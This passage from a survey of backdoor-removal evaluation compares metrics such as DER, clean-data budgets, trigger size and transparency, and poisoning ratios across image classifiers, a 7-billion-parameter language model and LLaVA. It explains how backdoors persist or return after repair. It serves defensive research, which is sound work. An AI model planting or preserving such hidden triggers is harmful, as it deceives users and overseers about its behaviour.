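| Good repair | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Repair with poor recovery | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Repair that raises accuracy | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Network that calls everything a ship | 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

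DER is the same for the repair that restores the correct labels and the one that leaves more than half of the triggered images misclassified. RIR differs between them. It is also far lower for the destroyed network than for the unrepaired backdoored network, because a network that cannot recognise anything cannot recover the true labels.

A defense that ruins the model can still score well under DER, because DER counts a point of attack success as much as a point of accuracy, and there are usually more points of attack success to remove than accuracy to lose. The problem is worse on harder datasets, where accuracy starts lower. If a backdoored Tiny ImageNet model has 58% accuracy, a defense that reduces its accuracy to chance while removing an attack with a 99% success rate gets a DER of 0.71.

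Published results contain milder versions of this. The FT-SAM paper reports nearly equal DERs for two very different outcomes. ABL removed an attack called SIG but lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 84% to 48%, and it received a DER of 0.81. Fine-tuning against the Trojan attack received 0.82, and that model kept almost all of its accuracy, at 93%, but the trigger still worked 36% of the time.

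The highest possible DER also depends on the attack. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the model assign each class the label of the next class, instead of assigning every input to a single target. One model backdoored this way on Tiny ImageNet had an attack success of only 28%, so even a perfect repair could not have scored above 0.64. FT-SAM reduced attack success to 2% and scored 0.61. An average DER over several attacks therefore depends on both the quality of the repairs and the strength of the attacks, so two averages are comparable only if they cover the same backdoored models.

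### When a repair raises accuracy

Both composites treat a gain in clean accuracy as zero loss. If a repair raises the example victim's clean accuracy from 91% to 93% and leaves 1% attack success, DER is (0.98 − 0 + 1) / 2 = 0.99. A repair that left accuracy at 91%, with the same attack success, would also score 0.99.

This clipping can reverse a ranking. In the FT-SAM paper, one model backdoored by a clean-label attack started at 84.6% accuracy. FT-SAM raised accuracy to 90.7% and left 3.5% attack success, for a DER of 0.982. ANP lowered accuracy to 82.6% and left 0.2% attack success, for a DER of 0.989. ANP scored higher despite ending eight points less accurate, because DER gives no credit for FT-SAM's six-point accuracy gain. Without the clip, FT-SAM would have scored 1.013, which is outside the intended range.

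The paper's reason for the clip is that a rise in accuracy or attack success "rarely occurs", but its main CIFAR-10 table does not support this. FT-SAM raised accuracy against four of the ten attacks and also raised the average. Xu and colleagues calculated DER from BackdoorBench's public results for five defences. The clip took effect in 13 of 15 results for three attacks whose victims were under-trained, and in none of 25 for five attacks whose victims were properly trained. A signed change in accuracy, such as ARR, shows any gain, although a gain can also mean that the victim was a poor model before the repair.

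### Absolute and relative losses

DER uses the absolute loss in percentage points, while ARR divides this loss by the victim's accuracy. Dunnett and colleagues prefer the ratio because victims start with very different accuracies. A 10-point loss is 11% of a normal CIFAR-10 network's accuracy (93.7%) and 17% of a Tiny ImageNet network's (57.8%).

Neither measure is right for every purpose. On GTSRB, a fall in accuracy from 98.1% to 96.1% gives an ARR of only 0.02, but the model now makes about twice as many mistakes. For a system that reads traffic signs, the number of mistakes may matter more. If a paper reports accuracy before and after the repair, readers can calculate whichever loss they need, which they cannot do from ARR or DER alone.

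A poor RDR can have several causes. The trigger may still work, the model may assign triggered images to a third class, or the repair may have damaged the model's ability to recognise images in general. Dunnett and colleagues found that RDR was often worse than ASR and ARR together would suggest. Misclassifying triggered images is therefore a separate failing in many repaired models, and readers need all three scores to detect it.

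### Losses in single classes

Clean accuracy is an average over classes, and a repair can damage one class badly without moving the average much. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measured the loss for each class c as

D_c = max(0, accuracy on class c before the repair − accuracy on class c after it)

They reported the largest of these losses and the average loss over the worst-hit fifth of the classes. With C classes of equal size, a loss of δ points in one class lowers overall accuracy by δ/C points, and a gain in another class can offset that drop.

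In one experiment, the D3 method repaired a CIFAR-100 model that had an input-specific trigger. Attack success fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.7 points, so the repair was nearly perfect by the usual scores. In each of three runs, however, accuracy fell by 24 to 26 points in at least one class. When ANP repaired a CIFAR-100 model backdoored with BadNets, accuracy fell by 1.9 points overall and by 52 points in the worst-affected class.

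CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so a loss of a few points in one class can be due to chance, especially when that class is picked as the worst of 100. A loss of 52 points is too large to be due to chance, and in all three runs the class with the largest loss was the attacker's target.

Damage to the target class can look like successful removal. Suppose the target class is "bird" and a repair stops the model from ever giving that answer. Attack success drops to zero, and because the test leaves out real birds, it does not show that the model now misclassifies all of them. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by about 9 points, but the DER is still about 0.95. With 100 classes, clean accuracy would fall by at most one point. Recovery accuracy might not reveal the problem either, because the model could still label triggered ships and frogs correctly.

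Repair often harms another class more than the target, though. Song and colleagues examined 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, and in 36 of them the target was not the worst-hit class in any run. Checking only the target class would therefore miss most of the severe losses they found.

### Averages, thresholds and a minimum accuracy

An average attack success rate can come from a mix of complete successes and complete failures at removing the backdoor. In the FT-SAM paper, fine-tuning left an average attack success rate of 39% across ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The rate was below 11% for five attacks and above 65% for four. A median can hide failures because it does not reflect how bad they are. Dunnett and colleagues found that fine-pruning, BNP and CLP all had low median attack success but a long tail of results in which the backdoor survived.

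With a threshold, a study can report how often a method works as well as the average attack success. Xu and colleagues counted a backdoor as removed if attack success was 5% or less, and applied this rule to fourteen separately trained models backdoored with BadNets. After fine-pruning cut 20% of the channels, attack success averaged 6.2%. Ten of the models met the threshold, but in the worst of the other four the trigger still worked 32% of the time.

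The choice of cut-off affects the results. Xu and colleagues also applied the cut-off to average attack success to decide which of nine method settings to rank. Four qualified at 2%, five at 5% and six at 10%. Song and colleagues applied a 10% cut-off to each repaired model. A very strict cut-off would reject some harmless models, since clean controls had rates of up to 4.5%. Reporting the individual rates alongside the success count keeps the comparison from depending on one number.

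A success threshold also changes the reported accuracy if researchers average accuracy only over successful repairs. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, this raised the average accuracy loss from 2.1 to 2.5 points. Researchers need to state which average they report, because a method that rarely succeeds may be judged on the accuracy of a few unusual runs.

A limit on attack success, however strict, cannot by itself rule out destroyed models. Xu and colleagues found that an earlier version of their ANP code had produced networks with 10% accuracy, which they had counted as successful removals under their rule. They now also require clean accuracy to stay within 20 points of the victim model's. Abad and colleagues saw the same kind of failure on CIFAR-100 with a clean-label attack called Narcissus, where the defences that lowered attack success most did so by reducing clean accuracy to single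 digits.

A limit of 20 points on the drop in clean accuracy excludes only ruined models. It would accept a CIFAR-10 model that fell from 91% to 71%, which few owners would want to use, and on Tiny ImageNet it would allow the loss of a third of the model's accuracy. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* sets a much stricter limit, stopping pruning when clean accuracy has dropped by more than 5%. The right limit depends on what the model is for, but any fixed limit is better than none, because a network can have a high DER and still be unusable.

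### Low attack success does not prove erasure

Attack success rate measures how a model responds to one trigger at the time of testing. A low rate shows that this trigger no longer works well, but the network may still contain most of what it learned from the poisoned data.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested for such remains by briefly training repaired models on a little poisoned data and measuring how readily the backdoor returned. All the blind methods they tested had reduced attack success to a very low level, but all the repaired models quickly regained the backdoor. Attack success recovered by about 82% on average for ANP and 85% for FST.

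Any network can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned data, so this result would mean little without controls. Min and colleagues ran the same test on models that had never been poisoned and on models repaired by someone who knew the real trigger and could train on triggered images with correct labels. The attack success rate stayed low in both groups. This contrast is good evidence that the blind repairs left part of the backdoor in place. It also shows that more thorough removal is possible, at least with information that a blind defender lacks. Min and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each repair moves the weights away from the backdoored model. They also found that specially altered inputs could bring back the backdoor behaviour in repaired models without further changes to their weights, so the weakness does not depend entirely on further training.

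They report attack success both straight after the repair and after the later test. The first figure is relevant to an owner who will use the model unchanged and worries about the original trigger. The second matters more if somebody will fine-tune the model on possibly untrustworthy data, which is a common use for downloaded models.

Later work has applied the same idea to larger models. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compares fine-pruning, CLP and a new method, OrthoPurify, on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images and describes them. A small amount of poisoned data restored a high attack success rate after fine-pruning or CLP, but the rate rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify. The paper concludes that pruning suppresses the behaviour but leaves the underlying structure in the weights. The pruning result agrees with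 the earlier results on image classifiers. The case for OrthoPurify is less certain because the comparison included an undefended model but not one that had never been poisoned, so it is unclear how close the method comes to full removal.

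## Experiments that vary the amount of clean data

Papers on blind removal differ widely in how much clean data the defender gets. The table lists the amounts, as shares of the training set, that Xu and colleagues found in the six papers they audited.

| Method or benchmark | Clean data in the main results | Other amounts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Size not given | None |
| Neural Cleanse | 10% | None |
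| NAD | 5% | 0% to 20% |
| ANP | 1% | 0.1% to 10% |
| FT-SAM | 5% | 1% to 10% |
| BackdoorBench | 5% | None |

A reader who takes each method's score from its own paper may therefore compare a defender who has 1% of the data with one who has 10%. Later papers do not always report these percentages correctly. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Trap and Replace* that earlier work usually used 10%, citing the fine-pruning and NAD papers. But the NAD paper used 5%, and the fine-pruning paper gave no figure.

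Three of the six papers varied the amount of clean data. Li and colleagues compared NAD with three other methods, including mode connectivity repair (MCR), which trains a path of models between two backdoored networks and picks one from it. With 5% of the data, attack success averaged 7% after NAD and 26% after MCR across six attacks. With 20%, both methods brought the average close to zero.

The ANP paper varies the amount of clean data from 50 to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The FT-SAM paper reports its DER at three clean-data levels between 1% and 10%. Xu and colleagues point out that these papers vary the amount to check that a method is robust, and do not address the possibility that it could also change the accuracy losses they compare.

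Measuring the effect of clean data requires an experiment that changes only the amount of clean data, because results from different papers differ in too many other ways. BadNets still worked 99.7% of the time after fine-pruning with 2,500 images in Li and colleagues' experiments, but 5.3% of the time after fine-pruning with 500 images in Wu and Wang's. ANP reduced clean accuracy by an average of 1.5 points with 500 images in its own paper, but by 9.5 points with 2,500 images in *Trap and Replace*. The extra clean data is unlikely to have caused the worse results. Both came from a much narrower network, and the attacks and training recipes also differed.

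### Percentages, counts and images per class

Papers state budgets in three units, and the same figure can mean very different amounts on different datasets.

| Budget | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 images per class | 20 (0.04%) | 400 (0.4%) | 2,000 (0.16%) |
| 10 images per class | 100 (0.2%) | 2,000 (2%) | 10,000 (0.8%) |
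| 100 images per class | 1,000 (2%) | 20,000 (20%) | 100,000 (7.8%) |
| 1% of the training set | 500 (50 per class) | 1,000 (5 per class) | 12,800 (13 per class) |
| 5% of the training set | 2,500 (250 per class) | 5,000 (25 per class) | 64,000 (64 per class) |

A budget of 5% of the training set gives the defender 250 images per class on CIFAR-10 but only 25 on Tiny ImageNet. A budget of 100 images per class is 2% of CIFAR-10 and 20% of Tiny ImageNet. A study that averages results over datasets at either budget therefore mixes easy and hard cases, and the mix depends on whether the budget is a percentage or a number of images per class.

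The total count matters most to the person who has to collect and check the images. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) calculate in *Universal Backdoor Attacks* that 1% of their largest dataset, which has 6,000 classes, is more than 78,000 images. Checking these by hand would take more work than checking all of CIFAR-100. Min and colleagues designed ULRL for small clean sets because, they argue, large ones are often impractical or too expensive to obtain. A defender who downloads a model may not know how large its training set was, and so cannot calculate 1% of it. Readers don't have to guess when a paper gives the total count, the count per class and the percentage.

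### What equal access has to fix

If two methods each receive their own random sample of 500 clean images, one sample may be more representative than the other. This matters most with the smallest samples, where the only two pictures of a ship could be typical or odd. Giving every method the same images removes this difference. Repeating the comparison with several random samples shows whether the result depends on one of them.

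The clean images should also be chosen independently of the images the attacker poisons. If the same random draw determines both, the defender may, for example, receive the clean originals of images that the attacker altered. After Xu and colleagues corrected a link of this kind in their own experiments, the average drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank from 3.4 to 2.8 points, while the drop for a language model grew from 8.8 to 11.5 points.

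The clean images should come from the same source for every method, and the victim should have trained on all of them or on none. Wu and Wang trained their victims on 90% of CIFAR-10 and took the defender's images from the rest, while Li and colleagues used a subset of the clean training data. A network usually fits its training images almost perfectly, so they produce smaller errors than new images and change the weights less during fine-tuning. The same number of images may therefore have a different effect in the two set-ups.

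Validation images also have to count towards the clean-data budget. Fine-pruning and ANP may need them to decide how much to prune, while fine-tuning for a fixed number of epochs does not. If a paper gives each method 500 images for repair and lets some methods use 500 more for validation, those methods get twice as much clean data. Dunnett and colleagues warn that validation reduces the data left for repair, which hurts most when data are already scarce.

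A very small validation set is also unreliable. If a model's true accuracy is p, an estimate from m images has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / m )

For a model with 90% accuracy, the standard error of measured accuracy is 6.7 percentage points with 20 images, 1.9 points with 250 and 0.6 points with 2,500. In their main ANP experiments, Xu and colleagues pruned as much as they could without losing more than two points of accuracy on the defender's own images. With 250 validation images, chance could change the accuracy estimate by about that much. Testing the model on the same images before and after pruning reduces the error but does not remove it.

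### More images usually mean more training

Most papers fix the number of epochs, so a larger clean set also gives the method more chances to change the weights. The number of training steps is roughly

steps = epochs × (number of clean images) / (batch size)

Training for ten epochs with batches of 128 images takes about 40 steps on 500 images and about 3,900 on 50,000. If the larger set removes the backdoor and the smaller one does not, the reason could be the greater variety of images or the hundredfold increase in training steps.

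Xu and colleagues found that the fall in attack success and the loss of accuracy both broadly followed the sum of the learning rates over all steps. This sum is a rough measure of how far training can move the model, and it grows in proportion to the clean set when the epochs and learning rate are fixed. But three of their fine-tuning results against BadNets suggest that the sum is only part of the explanation:

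| Clean data | Epochs | Learning rate | Images processed, with repeats | Backdoors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0.05 | 25,000 | 8 of 8 |
| 20% | 10 | 0.02 | 100,000 | 6 of 10 |
| 5% | 100 | 0.01 | 250,000 | 1 of 8 |

The run with the least training had the highest learning rate and removed the most backdoors. Training for more steps at a low learning rate did not remove as many, even when the learning rate summed over all steps was larger. A claim about how much clean data fine-tuning needs is therefore incomplete without the learning rate.

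Fixing the number of steps would also bias the comparison, because the method would repeat a small clean set many more times than a large one, which encourages the model to memorise it. A study could run the experiment both with fixed epochs and with fixed steps. If more data helps in both, the extra training steps that larger sets get with fixed epochs cannot be the whole reason.

### From 1% to 100% of CIFAR-10

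In their main sweep, Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuning and fine-pruning with 500 to 50,000 clean images. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks with a BadNets trigger and, as a control for each, a matching network that was never poisoned. Fine-tuning ran for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.02. Fine-pruning removed the 30% of channels that clean images activated least in each of the wider convolutional layers, then fine-tuned the network for ten epochs at 0.01. They counted a repair as successful if attack success was 5% or less.

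The accuracy losses in the table are for the never-poisoned twins, so they show how much accuracy a model with no backdoor loses under each method.

| Clean data | Images | Fine-tuning: backdoors removed | Fine-tuning: accuracy lost | Fine-pruning: backdoors removed | Fine-pruning: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 0 of 10 | 0.28 | 9 of 10 | 3.79 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 1 of 10 | 0.57 | 10 of 10 | 3.19 |
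| 2.5% | 1,250 | 1 of 10 | 0.67 | 10 of 10 | 2.88 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 1 of 10 | 0.97 | 9 of 9 | 2.17 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1 of 10 | 1.06 | 9 of 9 | 1.72 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.72 | 10 of 10 | 1.21 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 10 of 10 | −0.08 | 9 of 9 | 0.28 |

Three of the fine-pruning rows cover nine models because one run did not finish.

Fine-pruning removed almost every backdoor even with 500 clean images, and more data mainly reduced the damage to the network. This makes sense because the method cuts the same share of channels however much clean data it has, then uses that data to help the network recover. Fine-tuning relies on the clean images to remove the backdoor, and at this learning rate it usually failed with less than 20% of the data.

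Fine-tuning's accuracy loss first rose and then fell as the amount of clean data grew. Xu and colleagues explain that more data at first mostly means more training steps, which pull the model away from its original solution, and that only a much larger clean set resembles the original training data closely enough to restore accuracy. At 1%, the loss was small because fine-tuning had barely changed the models. All ten backdoors survived, so the small loss does not indicate a good method.

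The fine-pruning results also make published accuracy losses harder to interpret. The methods in the audited papers had headline losses between 0.2 and 3.6 points, except FT-SAM, which had a reported gain. Fine-pruning's loss varies across almost that whole range when only the amount of clean data changes, so reported losses of 0.3 and 3.5 points could come from the same method tested with different amounts.

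The effect is larger when the repair is more drastic. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues pruned a clean ResNet-18 and let it recover on different amounts of data. Pruning 20% of the network lowered accuracy by 2.8 points with 1% of the data and by 0.3 points with all of it. Pruning 60% lowered it by 27.8 and 1.1 points, respectively. A strong setting that greatly reduces accuracy with 500 images may therefore do little harm with a large clean set, so the best setting for a method can change with the amount of clean data.

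The sweep covers one kind of trigger, one network and one setting of each method. A higher learning rate would change the fine-tuning columns. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.05 removed all eight backdoors with 5% of the data, but it also lowered the backdoored models' accuracy by 4.3 points. The last row of the table is more useful as a reference than as a realistic case, because a defender with all 50,000 clean images could train a new model.

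Xu and colleagues ran a similar sweep on a language model with about 7 billion parameters. They kept training at 250 steps and varied the clean set from 250 to 4,000 examples. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor every time. It also lowered the never-poisoned twin's score on a broad knowledge test by 13.4 points with 250 examples, 7.5 with 1,000 and 14.4 with 4,000, with no trend. The experiment used only one backdoored model, and two of the ten runs had spikes in training loss, so it is better evidence of unstable training than of the value of clean data.

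### From 2 to 100 images per class

Dunnett and colleagues tested much smaller amounts of clean data on a far wider range of models. They used 288 combinations of attack, dataset, network and poisoning ratio, and gave each method 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. They repeated each test with ten random selections of images. On CIFAR-10, they used at most 1,000 images, less than half of BackdoorBench's usual 2,500. Their range overlaps with that of Xu and colleagues only between 500 and 1,000 images.

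The detailed results are for the methods that did best overall. The table shows the direction of each change as the clean set shrank. PBE, which does not appear in the earlier sections, alters copies of clean images so that the model misclassifies them, then fine-tunes the model on the originals and the copies, all with the correct labels.

| Method | What happened with fewer clean images |
|---|---|
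| BNP | Clean accuracy and recovery stayed stable |
| ANP | Clean accuracy and recovery stayed stable, but median attack success rose |
| NPD | Attack success and recovery changed little, but the loss of clean accuracy grew noticeably |
| FT-SAM, NAD and PBE | Clean accuracy and recovery both became much worse |
| SAU | Clean accuracy and recovery became worse, but less so than for the other fine-tuning methods |

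Pruning methods were more stable than fine-tuning methods on the whole, though ANP and NPD each got worse on one score. Dunnett and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. A fine-tuning method can change millions of weights to fit a few images, and the added terms in methods such as FT-SAM do not keep the whole model close to its original weights. ANP learns only one mask value per neuron, which fits this explanation. BNP uses the clean images only to measure activations, without any gradient descent.

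The two sweeps seem to give conflicting results for fine-tuning. Dunnett and colleagues found that fine-tuning methods lost more accuracy when data were scarce, while plain fine-tuning in Xu and colleagues' experiments lost less accuracy with 1% of the data than with 5% or 10%. The amount of training probably explains much of the difference. Xu and colleagues' smallest run had only ten epochs over 500 images, so the model changed little. Dunnett and colleagues used BackdoorBench's default settings for the methods it includes, and its fine-tuning runs for 100 epochs. Training on the same 20 images 100 times makes overfitting more likely. Dunnett and colleagues' detailed results also cover FT-SAM, NAD, PBE and SAU, which change the model more than plain fine-tuning does.

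Pooling the datasets makes the size of the effect hard to judge. At 2 images per class, the results combine CIFAR-10 runs that use 20 images in total with Tiny ImageNet runs that use 400. The direction of the effect is still credible because all three budgets use the same mix of datasets, but it is less clear how much data a method needs on any one dataset.

When a defender has only a handful of clean images per class, a fine-tuning method is likely to damage the model, though the defender may notice this if enough images are left for validation. ANP's weakness is harder to notice because its clean accuracy stays stable while more of the backdoor survives, which the defender cannot measure without the trigger.

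### A backdoor that survived 1% of ImageNet

Schneider and colleagues built a backdoor that a few thousand clean images were far from enough to remove, although results on CIFAR-10 may suggest that this many is plenty. The backdoor can make the network classify an image as any of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes. Its trigger is a grid of 30 black or white squares in the corner of the image, and the pattern encodes the class the attacker wants. Similar classes have similar patterns, so poisoned images for one class help the network learn the triggers for others. With 2,000 poisoned images, about two per class, the attack succeeded 80% of the time.

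Schneider and colleagues then gave four methods 1% of the clean data, about 12,800 images. They stopped any method that reduced clean accuracy by more than 2%. Attack success remained at 70% after fine-tuning and Neural Cleanse, and at 74% after fine-pruning and NAD. When the attacker had used 5,000 poisoned images, no method lowered attack success by more than about one point.

To find out how much data would be enough, they fine-tuned the model from the 2,000-image attack on larger and larger clean sets. Complete removal took about 40% of the training set, or 512,466 images. Because more clean data were available, they also doubled the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.001 and added weight decay of 0.001. The comparison with the 1% result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

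The 40% figure applies to one attack, one network and one method with a strict limit on accuracy loss. Schneider and colleagues found a roughly linear trade-off between how much accuracy a defender will give up and how far the defence can weaken the backdoor, so a looser limit might have reduced the data needed. Other learning rates might also have reduced it, since the learning rate mattered so much on CIFAR-10.

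The trigger's design may not be the main reason the methods failed. Schneider and colleagues also tested a simpler attack with a separate random patch for each class and 8,000 poisoned images. That attack still worked at least 98% of the time after each of the four methods. The difficulty may come from having a thousand targets, from the scale of ImageNet or from cautious repair settings, but this experiment does not separate these causes. The result shows that 1% of the training data is not always enough for blind removal. That 1% was 25 times as many images as the 500 that ANP used on CIFAR-10, so the percentage alone can be misleading.

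### One shared budget or several

Comparisons are simpler when every method gets one fixed amount of clean data. BackdoorBench gives its methods 5%, so researchers can add a new method without repeating every old experiment at several sizes. The results are useful to a defender who has about that much data, provided that the same sharing rules apply to every method.

Comparing methods at one budget can still give a misleading general ranking, because the better method can change with the budget. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, fine-pruning was clearly better than fine-tuning at removing the backdoor with 1% of the data. With all the data, both methods removed every backdoor, and fine-tuning gave slightly higher accuracy. A budget can also favour methods developed with a similar amount of data, because published settings usually suit that amount. Retuning each method at each budget would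 reduce this problem, but the tuning data would have to come out of the same budget.

Testing several amounts of clean data takes many runs. With three amounts and ten random selections of each, Dunnett and colleagues had to run each method 30 times on every victim model. A reasonable compromise is to test a few widely spaced sizes, such as 100, 500, 2,500 and 10,000 images on CIFAR-10, using the 2,500-image results for comparison with BackdoorBench. A claim that one method is better than another is much stronger if it holds at every size. If the ranking changes, the researchers can say which method suits which amount of data.

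Some papers reduce such a curve to one number, the size of the smallest clean set that removes the backdoor. That number depends on the cut-off for attack success, the permitted loss of accuracy, the learning rate and the number of steps. It should also be measured on several models, because it can vary widely between them. When Xu and colleagues' ten CIFAR-10 models were fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.02, it ranged from 2% to more than 20%.

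Methods that use no clean data can be shown as a flat line on a graph of performance against the amount of clean data. Dunnett and colleagues left CLP out of their plots of data availability because it is data-free, but including it would show how many clean images another method needs to outperform it. CLP's line is flat only if its cut-off stays fixed, because any clean images used to choose the cut-off count as data the method uses.

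Methods that use other kinds of data, such as BNP and BCU, need a separate label on the graph. *Trap and Replace* needs the poisoned training set as well as clean images. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues gave it the same 5% of clean data as NAD, ANP and I-BAU, but it also trained on the poisoned set from the start. Its lower average attack success, 4.8% against 9.8% for I-BAU, therefore does not show that it uses the clean images better.

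## Experiments that vary the trigger and the poisoned model

A fair comparison gives every method an equally difficult backdoor to remove, as well as the same clean images. In a matched comparison, every method starts from the same victim checkpoints, which are saved copies of the backdoored models' weights. This keeps the architecture, the target class, the poisoning ratio, and the trigger's pattern, size, position and opacity the same for every method. The researchers then test each repaired model with the trigger that the attacker used in training.

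Comparisons of removal methods are more reliable when researchers share poisoned models rather than just the attack settings. Wu and colleagues observe that attack success often fluctuates widely when researchers repeat an attack, because each run poisons a different random set of images. They compared four ways of choosing which images to poison. At a 10% poisoning ratio, most of them gave similar results. At 1%, choosing at random or choosing images that a clean model could not easily assign to one of two classes generally worked better than the other two. Two teams that each poison a random 1% of CIFAR-10 may therefore end up with backdoors of different strength. Later papers can avoid this by downloading BackdoorBench's poisoned models and data.

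Many published results are not matched in this sense. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks and defences for image classifiers, gives the example of two well-known attacks, TrojanNN and Latent Backdoor. Their results were hard to compare because researchers had tested them with different trigger shapes, sizes and transparencies, and on different datasets and networks.

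### Size, transparency and arrangement

Pang and colleagues measured how a trigger's size and transparency affect eight attacks. Transparency, α, is the weight of the original pixel, or 1 − λ in the earlier formula for a blended trigger. A trigger with α = 0 is solid, and one with α = 0.8 supplies a fifth of each pixel's value. The formula in their TrojanZoo paper instead gives the weight α to the trigger's pixel, which does not fit the paper's results. Anyone who copies that formula would swap solid and faint triggers.

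The main tests used CIFAR-10, with ten models for each setting, and allowed clean accuracy to fall by at most 3%. At a transparency of 0.8, enlarging the trigger from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels raised attack success by less than 10% for most attacks. Transparency had a much larger effect, and most attacks with a 3×3 trigger weakened sharply once it passed 0.6.

A faint trigger can fail even when it is much larger than a solid one that works. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, BadNets succeeded 90% of the time with a solid 3×3 patch. With a 7×7 patch at a transparency of 0.8, it succeeded 11% of the time, which is about chance.

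Trigger size matters at the extreme. A single solid pixel was enough for most attacks on CIFAR-10, but a single pixel with a transparency of 0.3 failed for every attack on the ImageNet subset. The arrangement of the pixels also matters, so a paper that reports only their number omits important information. When Pang and colleagues scattered nine trigger pixels at random instead of placing them in a 3×3 square, the success rate of BadNets rose from 72% to 98%.

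BackdoorBench includes similar sweeps for eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues varied the patch size for BadNets, the blending strength for the blended attack and comparable settings for the others, and found that attack success depended strongly on trigger strength. With the label-consistent attack, success dropped significantly when the trigger's visibility setting, which ranged from 0.1 to 1, fell below 0.2. For WaNet, which has two settings, the size of the grid that controls the warp had to reach a certain level before the other setting had any effect.

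These sweeps measured attack success before any repair, so they show that trigger settings change the strength of the victim model's backdoor, but not whether a stronger trigger is harder to remove. It could be harder because the network has learned it more firmly, or easier because it changes the weights in a more distinctive way.

The effect of trigger size may also depend on the defence. Pang and colleagues tested two tools that look for triggered inputs. NEO, which covers parts of an image and checks whether the prediction changes, detected larger triggers more often. STRIP, which mixes the image with clean ones, was less sensitive to size and did slightly worse with larger triggers. Neither tool repairs the model, but the result shows that the choice of trigger size can favour one defence over another.

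### Testing with the trigger used in training

A backdoor may not activate if the trigger differs from the one in the training data. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) describes experiments with a small square trigger in the bottom right corner. Attack success was sensitive to the square's position and brightness in the test images. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), a closely related paper, reports the same for a 3×3 black-and-grey square.

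Wu and colleagues trained BadNets models with the trigger patch in one of five positions and tested each model with the patch in all five. On CIFAR-10, a patch in the top right corner could activate a backdoor trained with one in the top left, but a patch in either bottom corner could not. Random horizontal flips during training might explain this, since they move a patch between left and right but not between top and bottom, but the pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100. Backdoors were generally more robust to such changes when the poisoning ratio was higher.

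A misplaced trigger in the test images can make a repair look successful. If the test code crops or resizes images after adding the patch, attack success may be low even though the backdoor is intact. Researchers can catch this error by running the same test on the poisoned model before repair. If attack success is also low there, the problem is in the test or the poisoned model, and the low rate after repair doesn't show that the repair worked.

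In BackdoorBench's tests of the blended attack and SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern to the image, a stronger trigger at test time usually produced higher attack success, provided the model had learned the backdoor from a trigger above some minimum strength. Those tests used unrepaired models, but they suggest testing repaired models with stronger triggers too, because a repair might suppress the trigger at its training strength and still leave the model vulnerable to a stronger one. The matched score should use the training trigger, with any result for a stronger one reported separately.

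### Why small patches suit Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse looks for a class with an unusually small mask, and the attacker's trigger is one of the masks the search could find. A solid 3×3 patch has a mask of size 9, so a thorough search should find a mask of about 9 or less for the target class. If the other classes need masks of, say, 50, the target stands out.

A blended trigger over the whole image gives no such guarantee. With a blending strength of 0.2, the equivalent mask is 0.2 at each of CIFAR-10's 1,024 pixel positions, for a total size of about 205. The search might still find a smaller mask that activates the backdoor. If it does not, no class stands out, and the repair never starts. A warping trigger fits the method's assumptions even less, because no fixed mask and pattern can reproduce it.

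A small trigger helps Neural Cleanse but does not ensure detection. In TrojanZoo's tests with solid 3×3 triggers, Neural Cleanse found masks with an average size of 5.0 for BadNets, and the target class's anomaly index was 3.1, above the usual cut-off of 2. Against IMC, an attack that optimises the trigger and the model together, the average mask size was 8.6 and the index was only 1.7. Pang and colleagues suggest that IMC evades detection because it distorts the model less.

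A comparison that uses only small patches favors Neural Cleanse, which was designed for them. Leaving small patches out would be unfair to the method, since real attackers may use them. Testing several trigger sizes shows where the method stops working.

### More poison can make removal easier

In a separate 2023 study of trigger characteristics, Abad and colleagues found that poisoning a larger share of images generally increased attack success but somewhat reduced clean accuracy. A larger share plausibly also makes the backdoor harder to remove.

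Wu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with poisoning ratios of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. Without a defence, attack success mostly rose with the ratio. After fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD or Neural Cleanse, all of which fine-tune the model on clean images, it typically rose at first and then fell sharply. These methods removed more of the backdoor at the highest ratio than at intermediate ones.

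To find out why, Wu and colleagues examined fine-tuning against the label-consistent attack. Before fine-tuning, the model trained with 5% poisoned data correctly classified 99% of the clean images the defender would use, while the model trained with 10% classified only 92% correctly. With 2,500 clean images, that is about 25 errors versus 200. Fine-tuning therefore barely changed the first model, but it changed neuron activations much more in the second.

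This example is extreme, however, because a label-consistent attack alters only images of the target class, which make up exactly 10% of CIFAR-10. At a 10% ratio, every training image of that class carries the trigger, so the victim never trains on a clean one. Many of the extra errors probably come from this class. BadNets alters images from across the dataset and leaves most of every class unchanged, so its victims should fit clean data better at the same ratio. Attack success also rose and fell with other attacks, but the 99% and 92% figures may be a weaker explanation in those cases.

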